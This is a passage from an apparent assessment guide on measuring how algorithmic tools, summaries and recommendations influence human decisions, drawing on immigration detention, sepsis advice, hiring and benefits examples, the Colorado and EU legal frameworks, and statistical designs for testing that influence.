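Although officers could still release people, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimates that the change cut releases, including releases on bond, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Because the change was sudden, he could separate its effect from slower trends. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed those recommendations nearly as often as before. Supervisors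 also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

The missing option may not account for the whole fall. ICE also changed the tool so that it referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the changed flight-risk scores from that of the changed recommendations. Some people who would once have received a recommendation to release now received one to detain, which may itself have contributed to the fall. Independent judges might have reacted less than ICE officers, who answer to supervisors.

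In New York the fall was much steeper. The first two rows below come from Hellerstein's opinion and the last from Newsday.

| Period | Released without bond | Given bond | People rated low risk who were released or given bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% | 47% (409 of 874) |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | Under 0.1% | 4% (12 of 322) |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% | Not reported |

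A national software change that halved releases overall can't explain all of this. The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, alleged that the New York office also had an unwritten policy of releasing almost nobody. They sued on 28 February 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

ICE denied that the policy existed. It argued that a supervisory officer made the final decision after using the tool, and that staff were departing from the tool's recommendations more often than before. Hellerstein replied that neither point explained why refusals had risen so steeply. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, and on 31 March 2020 he barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. He ruled on the policy and did not find that the software caused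 anyone's detention. But he used the office's own outcome data to test the claim that a person decides each case, and an assessor can do the same.

The injunction left open what should happen to the tool. In December 2020, NYCLU's *Notice of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* asked the court to make ICE set aside the June 2017 changes. The parties settled in March 2022, and ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case. In 2025, the judge ruled that the New York office had not complied and ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

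### A short list of options

An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that a list of options is not necessarily more neutral than a recommendation, even though the person still has to choose. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 US critical care physicians. Each read four to six descriptions of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans.

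The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one type of AI advice:

- a single recommended treatment;
- "options to consider", the two or three plans with the lowest predicted risk of death;
- "options to avoid", the one to three plans with the highest predicted risk.

Each physician received no advice on one randomly selected case. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every plan beforehand. The table compares how often physicians chose plans on the "options to consider" list with how often unaided physicians chose the same plans.

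| Quality of the list | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Good | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| Poor | 1.8% | 17.8% |

Lists with poor advice led physicians, in about one decision in six, to choose a plan they hardly ever chose unaided. Lists with good advice did not shift choices towards the listed plans significantly more, so the physicians seem to have had trouble telling good lists from poor ones.

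The list of options to avoid had little effect overall. The choice of listed plans fell from 10.2% to 4.6%, a difference that chance could explain, and physicians rarely chose those plans anyway. But when the list included a good treatment, the share choosing a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A warning can therefore keep physicians from choosing a good option that is still available.

An evaluation that measured only the quality of decisions would have missed the influence of the list of options to consider. Physicians who saw the list chose one of the best plans 47.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have achieved only 31.8%. They often moved to a plan next to the recommended one.

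The AI model could not recommend conditional plans, such as giving a little fluid and starting a drug to raise blood pressure only if the fluid didn't work, because it had no category for them. Physicians could still choose these plans because the researchers had included them on the answer form. In one case, physicians who saw the single recommendation chose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. If a hospital built its ordering screen from the model's categories, that option would be missing without anyone having decided to remove it.

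Physicians' reports of the AI's influence didn't match the shift in their choices. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. Yet showing a list of options to consider raised the choice of listed plans by 22.9 points, compared with 18.8 for the single recommendation. Part of that gap may be due to the longer list. Still, an assessor shouldn't rely on staff interviews to decide which screen influenced staff most.

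Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis of listed plans after they had collected the data. It used six written cases, three with good lists and three with poor ones, all chosen because they were difficult. About 87% of the physicians worked in academic settings. The physicians could see the other plans throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of highlighting some options, not of hiding the rest.

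### What summaries leave out

A summary can favour one group even when the underlying files contain the same facts. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Language models then summarised both versions. Google's Gemma included more about physical and mental health problems in its summaries for men and used more direct language, while its summaries for women more often understated their needs. Meta's Llama 3 produced no gender differences on any measure.

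Councils allocate care according to need, so a social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might offer a woman less help than a man with the same record, though Rickman did not test this. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are a poor guide to any product in use now. But an assessor can repeat the method on a current product by changing one personal detail in a file and comparing the summaries. The assessor should run each version several times, because a model may summarise the same file differently each time.

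Omission can also affect everyone. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked notes that a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations. The notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences checked, and the clinicians rated about one in six of these omissions as major. They found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. The two rates can't be compared directly because they have different bases, but an omission may be harder for a doctor to notice than an invented symptom, which is at least on the page.

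### When the law covers a tool that summarises

Colorado's Act excludes from its definition of automated decision-making technology a tool used only to prepare or pass on information, for instance by summarising or translating it, so that a person can review administrative processing. It is unclear whether reviewing a job application counts as administrative processing.

Another exclusion covers the use of such technology to summarise, organise or present information for any kind of human review. It stops applying if the system also produces an inference, such as a score or a recommendation, that materially influences the outcome. The employer in the hiring case uses the same system to produce the summaries and the score, so it would lose this exclusion if the score influenced its decisions, even if the summaries were perfect.

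It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a product that only summarises. "Strong communicator" is an inference about the applicant, while "worked as a nurse from 2019 to 2023" repeats the CV. If a summary leaves out the reason for an employment gap, the company could argue that its product made no inference, because the omission asserts nothing. An applicant could reply that choosing three lines from a ten-page file requires an inference about what matters. The Colorado General Assembly didn't define "inference". On the company's reading, a summary made only of copied sentences could change who gets the job and still fall outside the Act.

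The European Commission draft is stricter about hidden material. Its example is software that scans visa files, converts them to searchable text, sorts documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. This could qualify for the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The software loses that exemption if it does any of the following:

- ranks documents in a way that evaluates them;
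- filters out or hides documents;
- labels material "useful" or "less useful";
- suggests next steps or assesses credibility.

Hiding a document is enough, even if the software draws no conclusion about the applicant.

The Commission's draft can be read either way on whether summarising a person's file is preparatory, but the narrower reading, under which it is not, seems better. A supplier could argue that summarising is like indexing, searching and linking, which count as preparatory because they add structure without assessing anyone. But the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and limits preparatory output to general input, such as a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case. A summary of one person's file is about that case, and if officers read it in place of the file, leaving out a document has much the same effect as hiding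 it. Splitting the product into a summariser and a scorer wouldn't help the supplier either, because the Commission looks at their joint output.

### Is a neutral summary an influence?

The best argument against counting a neutral-looking summary as influence is that all presentation involves selection, including the cover notes that clerks wrote long before software did. An official with ten minutes to read a 200-page file will skip most of it even without a summary, and a good summary may show them a fact on page 140 that they would have missed. If every summary counted as material influence, the law would cover a large share of ordinary office software.

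These are good reasons not to presume harm, but they don't show that summaries have no effect. Offices buy summarising software so that staff can read less of the file. The software also repeats its omissions more consistently than a group of clerks would. One clerk may tend to leave out why an applicant stopped working while another includes it, but if the software tends to leave it out, every applicant who took time off to care for a relative faces the same omission.

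Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the summary with. Almost any summary loses something compared with a careful reading of the whole file, but it may be an improvement on what staff would have read without it. The second comparison fits the definition of influence used here, and access logs can help with it. If officers opened 90% of files before they had summaries and 30% afterwards, the summaries have probably replaced reading the files. If they opened 30% throughout, the summaries may have added information, and could still have changed decisions, perhaps for the better.

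### Comparing the file with the screen

An assessor can test for omission by comparing what was in the file with what the decision-maker saw:

1. Draw a random sample of cases and obtain the screens and summaries as saved at the time. A summary generated again later may contain different facts.
2. Ask a reader who hasn't seen the summary, the score or the outcome to mark every fact in the full file that bears on the decision, and to record whether it helps or hurts the person.
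3. Check whether each fact appeared on the screen.
4. Count the omissions separately for helpful and harmful facts.
5. Have some new reviewers decide the cases from the full files and others decide them from the summaries alone. Neither group should see the score or the original decision.

Suppose the assessor in the hiring case samples 50 applicants whose files nobody opened, and the reader marks 400 facts.

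| Facts | In the files | In the summaries | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful to the applicant | 240 | 96 | 144 (60%) |
| Harmful to the applicant | 160 | 112 | 48 (30%) |
| All | 400 | 208 | 192 (48%) |

The difference between the two groups of facts matters more than the overall omission rate of 48%, because a three-line summary has to leave things out. If the software had dropped both kinds equally often, it would have left out about 115 helpful facts instead of 144. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since applicants pad their CVs with minor achievements. The assessor should check whether it remains among the facts that the reader considered most important.

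Reviewers with only the summaries would interview eight of the 50 applicants, while those with the full files would interview 14. Six applicants are in both groups, so the decision differs for ten people. Eight of them would get an interview only if reviewers had the full file, and two only if reviewers had just the summary.

The summaries didn't necessarily cause all ten differences, because two people who read the same file can also disagree. The assessor can measure this by giving the full files to another set of reviewers. If the two sets that read full files disagree about five of the 50 applicants, ordinary disagreement could account for about half of the ten. The direction of the differences is also informative, but a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time even if the summaries made no difference. Such a split is a reason to test more files, but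 it is not yet a finding. With 200 files and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 8, which would almost never occur by chance.

To find out which omission matters, the assessor can add one missing fact to a summary and give it to new reviewers. For the applicant who spent three years caring for a relative, this would be one sentence from her cover letter. If reviewers reject her when the summary leaves out that sentence but interview her when it is included, the employer knows to fix that omission.

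The same approach works for other forms of omission. Reviewers can receive the documents that the software filtered out, the evidence for the other side, or a menu with the missing option restored. At least one group should have only the time that staff normally get, because unlimited reading time would make any summary look worse than it would in practice.

The file won't include facts that applicants weren't asked for on the application form, so this comparison can't reveal them. The assessor should also read the form and ask some rejected applicants what they would have added.

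## Measuring how far the output moves decisions

A small experiment can measure the summary's effect by giving some reviewers the full file and others only the summary, and the same approach can be used for any other output. The table ranks six methods by how well they usually show what people would have decided without the output.

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | How failure shows |
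|---|---|---|---|
| Showing or hiding the output at random | Control of the screen, and a record of the output even when hidden | Seeing the output on one case doesn't change how people decide others | The effect differs between people who see the output often and rarely |
| Random reordering | Control of the sort order, and a log of positions and opened files | Staff work from the order the software gives them | Staff re-sort the list, or the groups differ in quality |
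| A judgement recorded before the output appears | A form with two steps | Writing down a first view doesn't affect the final one | People change their minds as often when no output follows |
| Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off | Stored scores and many cases near the cut-off | Cases on either side are alike, and nothing else changes there | Cases pile up on one side, or applicants' ages jump at the cut-off |
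| Staggered introduction | Start dates for each team, and data from before | Without the system, the teams would have changed in the same way | The teams were already diverging |
| Logs alone | Complete records | The records include everything that affected both the output and the decision | The output "predicts" decisions equally well when nobody saw it |

The order isn't fixed. A staggered introduction belongs near the top if the organisation assigns the start dates at random, and a poorly run experiment can be worse than a careful cut-off comparison.

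### Why agreement and override rates mislead

An organisation's agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the output, means little unless the assessor also knows how often staff would have agreed unaided. All three offices below have 90% agreement and 10% overrides:

| Agreement with the output hidden | Agreement with it shown | Net change | Implied switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0% |
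| 75% | 90% | 15 points | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 80% |

The last column estimates how many disagreements turned into agreement:

implied switch rate = (agreement shown − agreement hidden) ÷ (1 − agreement hidden)

This formula assumes that seeing the output never moves anyone away from it. Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four classes that allow for such moves. "Always aligned" decisions match the output whether or not the person sees it, and "never aligned" ones match in neither case. "Yielding" decisions match only if the person sees the output, and "contrarian" ones only if the person doesn't. Suppose 100 decisions comprise 82 always aligned, 2 never aligned, 8 yielding and 8 contrarian. Agreement is 90% whether the output is hidden or shown, even though showing it changes 16 decisions.

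### Showing or hiding the output at random

In the hiring case, the employer could test the effect of the label "possible". When a recruiter opens a file with that label, the software randomly shows or hides the label. Over a year, recruiters open 1,000 such files across many vacancies, 500 in each group. They invite 90 people whose label they saw and 150 whose label the software hid.

display effect = 18% − 30% = −12 percentage points

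95% interval = −12 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 500), or about −17 to −7 points

Assigning files at random makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. But if the comparison counts only opened files, the label must not appear in the list before a recruiter opens the file. Otherwise, recruiters might open labelled files only when the job title looked promising, and the opened files in that group would be better than those in the other. The alternative is to assign the files earlier and count every file, opened or not.

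A rough formula gives the number of cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d around a typical rate p:

cases per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 5 points around a rate of 20% takes 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,000 cases per group. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points takes four times as many. An employer that opens 150 files per hiring round would need 14 rounds to reach 2,000 cases across two groups, even if every file had the right label. A small office that finds "no significant effect" should therefore report the confidence interval, which may include effects large enough to matter.

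Employers can run such tests on real vacancies. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied 1,108 candidates who had completed an interview with an AI system. They randomly assigned each candidate to recruiters who saw the system's report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which group they came from. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 34.

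The report also led recruiters to shortlist people with weaker résumé scores and stronger AI-assessed skills. The pass rates show that these choices suited the hiring manager better, but they don't show what share of shortlisting decisions the report changed. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the system's supplier.

### When one case affects the next

Each recruiter in that experiment either always saw the report or never did. Showing the same person the report in some cases and hiding it in others can give a wrong estimate of its effect if people adapt to how often they see it. Raji and Liu (2025) work out the size of this error in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*.

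In one model, people follow a tool more readily the more often they see it. Suppose the tool's recommended refusal rate is 20 percentage points higher than an official's unaided rate. When the two disagree, the official follows the tool with a probability of 30%, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of cases in which the tool is visible. If an experiment shows the tool in half the cases, that probability is 50% and the measured effect is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. In ordinary use, the official sees the tool every time, so the probability is 70% and the effect is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, which the experiment underestimates by 4 points.

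An experiment that shows officials half of the warnings can also overstate the effect of showing all of them, because officials may tire of warnings and respond to fewer as they see more. Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County bail data with simulated judges. Changing how often each judge saw the tool altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. They also argue that the original trial's check for carry-over between cases couldn't have detected this problem, because it reshuffled the order of cases without changing the overall share of cases in which the judge saw the tool.

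Assigning people instead of cases avoids most of this problem but reduces the information in the data, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other:

effective number of cases = cases ÷ [1 + (cases per person − 1) × similarity]

If 20 recruiters each review 100 files, and decisions by the same recruiter have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 files provide about as much information as 340 independent ones. Adding recruiters helps more than giving each recruiter more files.

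### Random reordering

To test how much a ranking affects decisions, the employer can shuffle applicants whose scores are too close to distinguish. For example, it could take 200 applicants within a few points of each other and randomly place 100 near the top of the list and 100 far down.

| | Placed high | Placed low | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 90 | 10 | 80 points |
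| Applicants invited | 36 | 4 | 32 points |
| Invitations per opened file | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Here, a file's position affected invitations only by changing whether recruiters opened it. A difference in the last row would be harder to interpret, because recruiters may be more selective about which low-placed files they open.

Applicants for the same vacancy also compete with each other, so inviting one can mean not inviting another. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025), a paper on experiments in online marketplaces, explains that randomising items within one list overstates an effect when customers switch between them. The display effect of −12 points could be overstated in the same way. Suppose only "possible" applicants compete and the employer always invites 24% of them. If half of them were shown with the label, recruiters might favour the others, inviting 18% of those with the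 label and 30% of those without it. Showing the label for everyone, or for nobody, would leave the rate at 24%.

The remedy is to randomise whole vacancies, so that everyone competing for a post has the same display, but this takes many vacancies. For a ranking, a less demanding option is to randomise the order for a limited period and use that period to estimate the effect of position. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) does this for managers' ratings of AI responses to work tasks, then uses the estimate to adjust ratings from a period when the order was not random. The adjustment is sound only if position had the same effect in both periods.

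### A judgement recorded before the output appears

Researchers often ask people to decide, show them the advice and then ask them to decide again. Suppose reviewers first agree with a tool in 150 of 200 cases and finally agree in 180. If nobody moved away from the tool, 30 of the 50 disagreements became agreements:

switch rate = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

The agreement rate rose only from 75% to 90%, which understates the tool's influence on reviewers who first disagreed with it. The assessor should count individual changes, because the totals can hide switches in opposite directions. If four reviewers who first agreed later moved away, 34 of the 50 who first disagreed must have switched towards the tool, a rate of 68%.

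For numbers, the equivalent is the weight of advice, the same quantity as w in the anchoring formula:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

A reviewer who goes from 40 to 55 after advice of 70 has a weight of 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, inverts this fraction, which would give 2. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice is 42, a random one-point change from 40 to 41 also gives 0.5. An average of 0.5 may also come from half the reviewers adopting the advice and half ignoring it, so the assessor should look at the individual values.

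*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 41,000 judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting fake videos. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They switched to its answer in 34% of disagreements where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong. These figures imply that they switched in just under 30% of disagreements overall. The 60% in the example would be high by comparison, though the tasks differ too much to set a standard.

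People may change their minds because they look twice, so a comparison group should take a second look without seeing the output. If 10 of that group's 50 initial disagreements (20%) turn into agreements anyway, the output accounts for about 40 points of the 60% switch rate. Writing down a first judgement can also make people stick to it, in which case the method understates the tool's usual influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also records people's confidence before and after the advice, which can reveal influence on someone whose choice stays the same.

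These measures don't show whether people were right to follow the tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats this question of "appropriate" reliance as separate and harder.

### Cases on either side of a cut-off

A cut-off comparison suits systems that are already in use, because the software has in effect assigned different labels to nearly identical people. In the benefits office that labels claims "high risk" from a score of 60, caseworkers investigated 20% of claims just below the cut-off and 50% just above it, a jump of 30 points. Suppose refusals jump from 8% to 11%. If the label affects refusals only by triggering investigations, the effect of those extra investigations is:

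3 points ÷ 30 points = 10%

About one in ten claims that caseworkers investigated because of the label ended in a refusal that wouldn't otherwise have happened. This result applies only to claims scoring near the cut-off of 60, and the effect may differ for a claim scoring 95. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls a regression discontinuity design "fuzzy" when crossing the cut-off changes the chance of a treatment without determining it, as with most advisory systems. It also warns that an organisation may have to start collecting scores specifically for this analysis.

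The assessor should count the cases just below and just above the score that triggers the label. If the label applies from 60, and 400 claims score 58 or 59 but only 150 score 60 or 61, someone may be adjusting claims to avoid it. If the counts don't change sharply at the threshold, adjustment is less likely but still possible, especially where the software scores the same case repeatedly.

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) uses hospital alerts to show the problem with analysing only each patient's highest score. An alert changes a patient's care, which changes the next score, so the highest score may be one that the alert affected. In one mathematical example, an alert that reduces risk by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1, even though the count of patients is smooth at the cut-off. Using a narrower band of scores doesn't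 correct the error. Using the first score recovers the true effect if early and late alerts work equally well. A benefits office that rescores claims after each investigation should therefore keep every score with its date.

A cut-off can also change the behaviour of people on both sides of it. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of students who study harder because a university has raised its admissions threshold. Similarly, job applicants may rewrite their CVs if they learn that software screens for certain words. Comparing people just above and below the cut-off would miss this effect, because both groups have responded to the same rule.

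### Staggered introduction

When teams start using a system on different dates, the assessor can compare how their decisions change. Suppose team A gets the system and its invitation rate falls from 30% to 22%. Over the same months, the rate for team B, which doesn't have the system yet, falls from 31% to 29%.

effect = (22 − 30) − (29 − 31) = −6 points

The comparison assumes that, without the tool, team A's rate would have fallen as much as team B's. To check this, the assessor should plot both teams' rates for the months before team A got the tool, and ask whether team A also got a new manager or new training. If the organisation gave the tool first to the team with the worst backlog, the teams probably weren't comparable.

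Wang and Baiocchi propose a stronger version that switches the tool on for some people and off for others at random times, while some always have it and some never do. It can separate a tool's first impression from the effect of long use. Suppose that, after six months, comparable recruiters have these invitation rates:

| Experience with the tool | Invitation rate |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 30% |
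| Got it today | 26% |
| Had it for six months | 20% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 24% |

The immediate effect is −4 points, and six months of habit adds −6, for a total of −10. Recruiters who lose the tool still have an invitation rate 6 points lower than those who never had it. Hiding the output from experienced recruiters would therefore measure only the −4 points, the difference between 20% with the output and 24% without it.

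This design needs many decision-makers. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it had a lower overall error than randomising each case only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past exposure mattered most, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered least. A small office may do better with the simpler test, if it accepts that the result could be biased. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed considered how the effect changes with repeated use.

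### Logs alone

Evaluators can rarely tell from logs whether recruiters followed a score or would have chosen the same people anyway. Statistical adjustment for age, qualifications and experience can account only for differences recorded in the database. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that caseworkers often know things about a person that administrative records omit.

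An outage can show how recruiters decide without the system's output. Suppose they normally invite high scorers at a rate 40 percentage points above that of low scorers. For two weeks, a fault hides the scores and lists applicants in arbitrary order, and the gap is still 35 points. If the applicants and vacancies were similar in both periods, only about 5 of the 40 points came from showing the scores and ranking applicants by them. Without an outage, the assessor should describe the 40-point gap as an association between scores and invitations.

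Better records would make later assessments easier. *Discretion in the Loop*, a 2025 study of college advising by Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs along with descriptions of how advisers used them.

### Averages and single features that hide an effect

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero, as in Dane County. In the hiring case, the labels could hardly change the overall invitation rate, because the number of interview places is fixed at 60. The assessor should compare who is invited as well as how many people are.

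In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians chose a plan adjacent to the recommended one, such as a slightly different dose of fluid, in 33.3% of cases without the recommendation and 33.2% with it. But the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although chance could explain the rise. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would have missed physicians who adapted poor advice instead of discarding it.

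The assessor should decide how to split the results by recommendation and by group before seeing the data, because on average one in 20 comparisons with no real effect will look significant at the usual 5% level.

Testing features separately can hide their joint effect. In the hiring case, removing the pre-selected "reject" raised the share of weak applicants whom recruiters kept from 5% to 15%. Suppose the employer also tests the label:

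| | Pre-selection on | Pre-selection off |
|---|---|---|
| Label shown | 5% | 15% |
| Label hidden | 6% | 30% |

Hiding the label alone adds 1 point and removing the pre-selection alone adds 10, but doing both adds 25. A test with all four groups can measure this interaction, but it needs about four times as many cases to estimate it as precisely as the effect of one feature. If that is too many, comparing all features on with all features off at least measures the effect of the whole system.

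Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on an AI interview. The first changed only what recruiters saw, and all its candidates had completed the interview. The second added the interview to a live hiring process with 34,493 applications, and about 75% of the people invited to the interview never completed it. The first experiment couldn't have shown this dropout, although it gave a cleaner estimate of the interview report's value to recruiters.

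### Testing on live decisions

The strongest methods treat real people differently at random, so the assessor needs to justify each version of the screen. Showing a deliberately false score is much harder to defend than hiding a label, which usually leaves the person with an ordinary human review. Lee and colleagues rejected a design that would knowingly show less favourable information about some university applicants, and instead chose at random between two models they considered equally defensible. An ethics board approved the protocol, but the researchers acknowledge that applicants who were shown with the lower of their two scores "bore a real consequence of the design".

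The case for a live test is strongest when nobody knows which version is better and the organisation would otherwise use one of them on everyone without finding out. It is weak when good evidence already favours one version. For example, a patient could die if a hospital hid a reliable alert from their doctor, and wanting to measure the alert's influence wouldn't justify that risk.

An organisation should set a stopping rule in advance and plan what to do for people the test has harmed. In the hiring example, recruiters invited 60 fewer people from the group with visible labels than from the group with hidden labels. The employer could have someone reconsider the rejected files with the label hidden, while the vacancies are still open.

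The law on the decision still applies during an experiment, as do data protection and discrimination law. If Colorado's Act covers the hiring tool, it may still cover an applicant when one label is hidden, because the score may have determined the applicant's place in the list. Both groups should get the same notices and the same chance of human review.

Other rules depend on who runs the test. US universities normally send research on people to an ethics board, while an employer testing its own software for internal purposes may have no such duty. The EU's AI Act sets separate conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before they go on the market, including a testing plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people affected. An assessor should get legal advice on the particular test, since calling it "quality control" doesn't settle which rules apply.

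### Past cases, test files and shadow running

If a live test is unacceptable, the assessor can have staff decide closed cases again, some with the output and some without. Nobody's outcome changes, and the files are realistic. The staff shouldn't have handled the cases before, and the files mustn't reveal the original decisions.

Invented test files allow more control. The assessor can give reviewers identical files with different scores, including wrong ones, because no applicant depends on the answer. But if half the scores are obviously wrong, reviewers will learn to distrust them, and the test will understate the influence of a tool that is usually right. Raji and Liu found this pattern in simulations that varied the tool's accuracy.

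In shadow running, the system produces output on live cases but staff don't see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used this method, which hospital governance teams could approve as a service evaluation because it didn't change care. In the US, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reports that such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must also consider whether the software is a medical device. Practice varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for such trials in health care.

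Shadow running provides a baseline by measuring how often staff decisions match the system's output when staff can't see it. If they match in 75% of cases and agreement rises to 90% after launch, the rise is evidence of influence, provided the cases and staff haven't changed. Shadow running can't measure influence by itself, because staff don't see the output. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, distinguishes shadow running from an interventional study, which measures how outputs change clinicians' decisions.

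### Whether people behave the same way at work

About three-quarters of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review took place in a laboratory or used written cases. People in a test may read more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because nothing depends on the result. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a paper on clinical decision systems, argues that a tool that seems effective in ideal conditions may fail in a real clinic. Schechtman and colleagues add that even a field trial may not predict later use, since people may rely on a tool less if its false alarms increase.

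Asking staff whether they trust the tool doesn't show how far it moves their decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. The paper therefore separately measures people's opinions of the AI, the influence they recognise and the changes in their decisions.

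An assessor can compare test results with logs of ordinary work. Suppose recruiters spend six minutes on each test file and override 30% of the outputs, but the logs show that they spend 90 seconds on similar cases at work and override 8%. The test probably understates the tool's influence, and the assessor should repeat it with the normal time limit. The assessor can also put a few test files into the ordinary queue, after telling staff that this will happen at some point but not which files they are. The employer must remove those files before they take an interview place from a real applicant.

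## Checking the human review and reaching a finding

An organisation can accept that a label influences decisions but argue that a competent person reviewed every case. Under California's rules and the version of Standard 2 that Colorado adopted, that argument can succeed even if the output changed some outcomes. The assessor therefore has to examine the human review as closely as the software.

### What counts as a real review

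The Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who also:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in conducting the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the main factors behind it.

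This definition applies to the review that a person can request after an adverse outcome, but rebutting the presumption of material influence depends on the earlier review by whoever made the original decision. If recruiters reject applicants in bulk and an appeals officer carefully rereads the files of the few who complain, the officer's work doesn't show how the recruiters treated everyone else. The definition is still a good checklist for both reviews.

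Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and that the October draft went further. That summary omits the Act's provisions on primary evidence and its ban on defaulting to the output. The objection is stronger against details the department added. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required, whenever feasible, a reviewer other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. It also barred senior managers from steering the reviewer, required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation, and prohibited the use of ADMT to assist in the review. The department has revised the text twice since, so the final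 rules may differ, but each of these requirements addresses a way a review can fail.

Two examples in the August draft show how much a "review" can vary. In one, a landlord's system counts rental violations against a tenant whom an investigation had cleared, and the reviewer has to consider evidence that the tenant was cleared. In the other, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The second review could catch a malfunction, but the credit score still determines the outcome.

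European rules call for much the same qualities. Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and the organisation should record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

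On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the data protection test in a case about Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff in a specialist risk team investigated such signals and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this as human intervention in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed and described the human role as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated.

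The two courts considered much the same procedure, and the appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff had contributed. Requiring two people to agree is not necessarily a stronger check than a single recruiter's click, because two people who see only the same fraud signal can make the same mistake.

### Checks on the review

| Requirement | Check | Sign of a nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Primary evidence | Which files the reviewer opened, in what order and for how long | Decisions saved before the file was open; long and short files taking the same time |
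| Authority | Overrides by ordinary staff, and who had to approve them | Only managers ever depart from the output |
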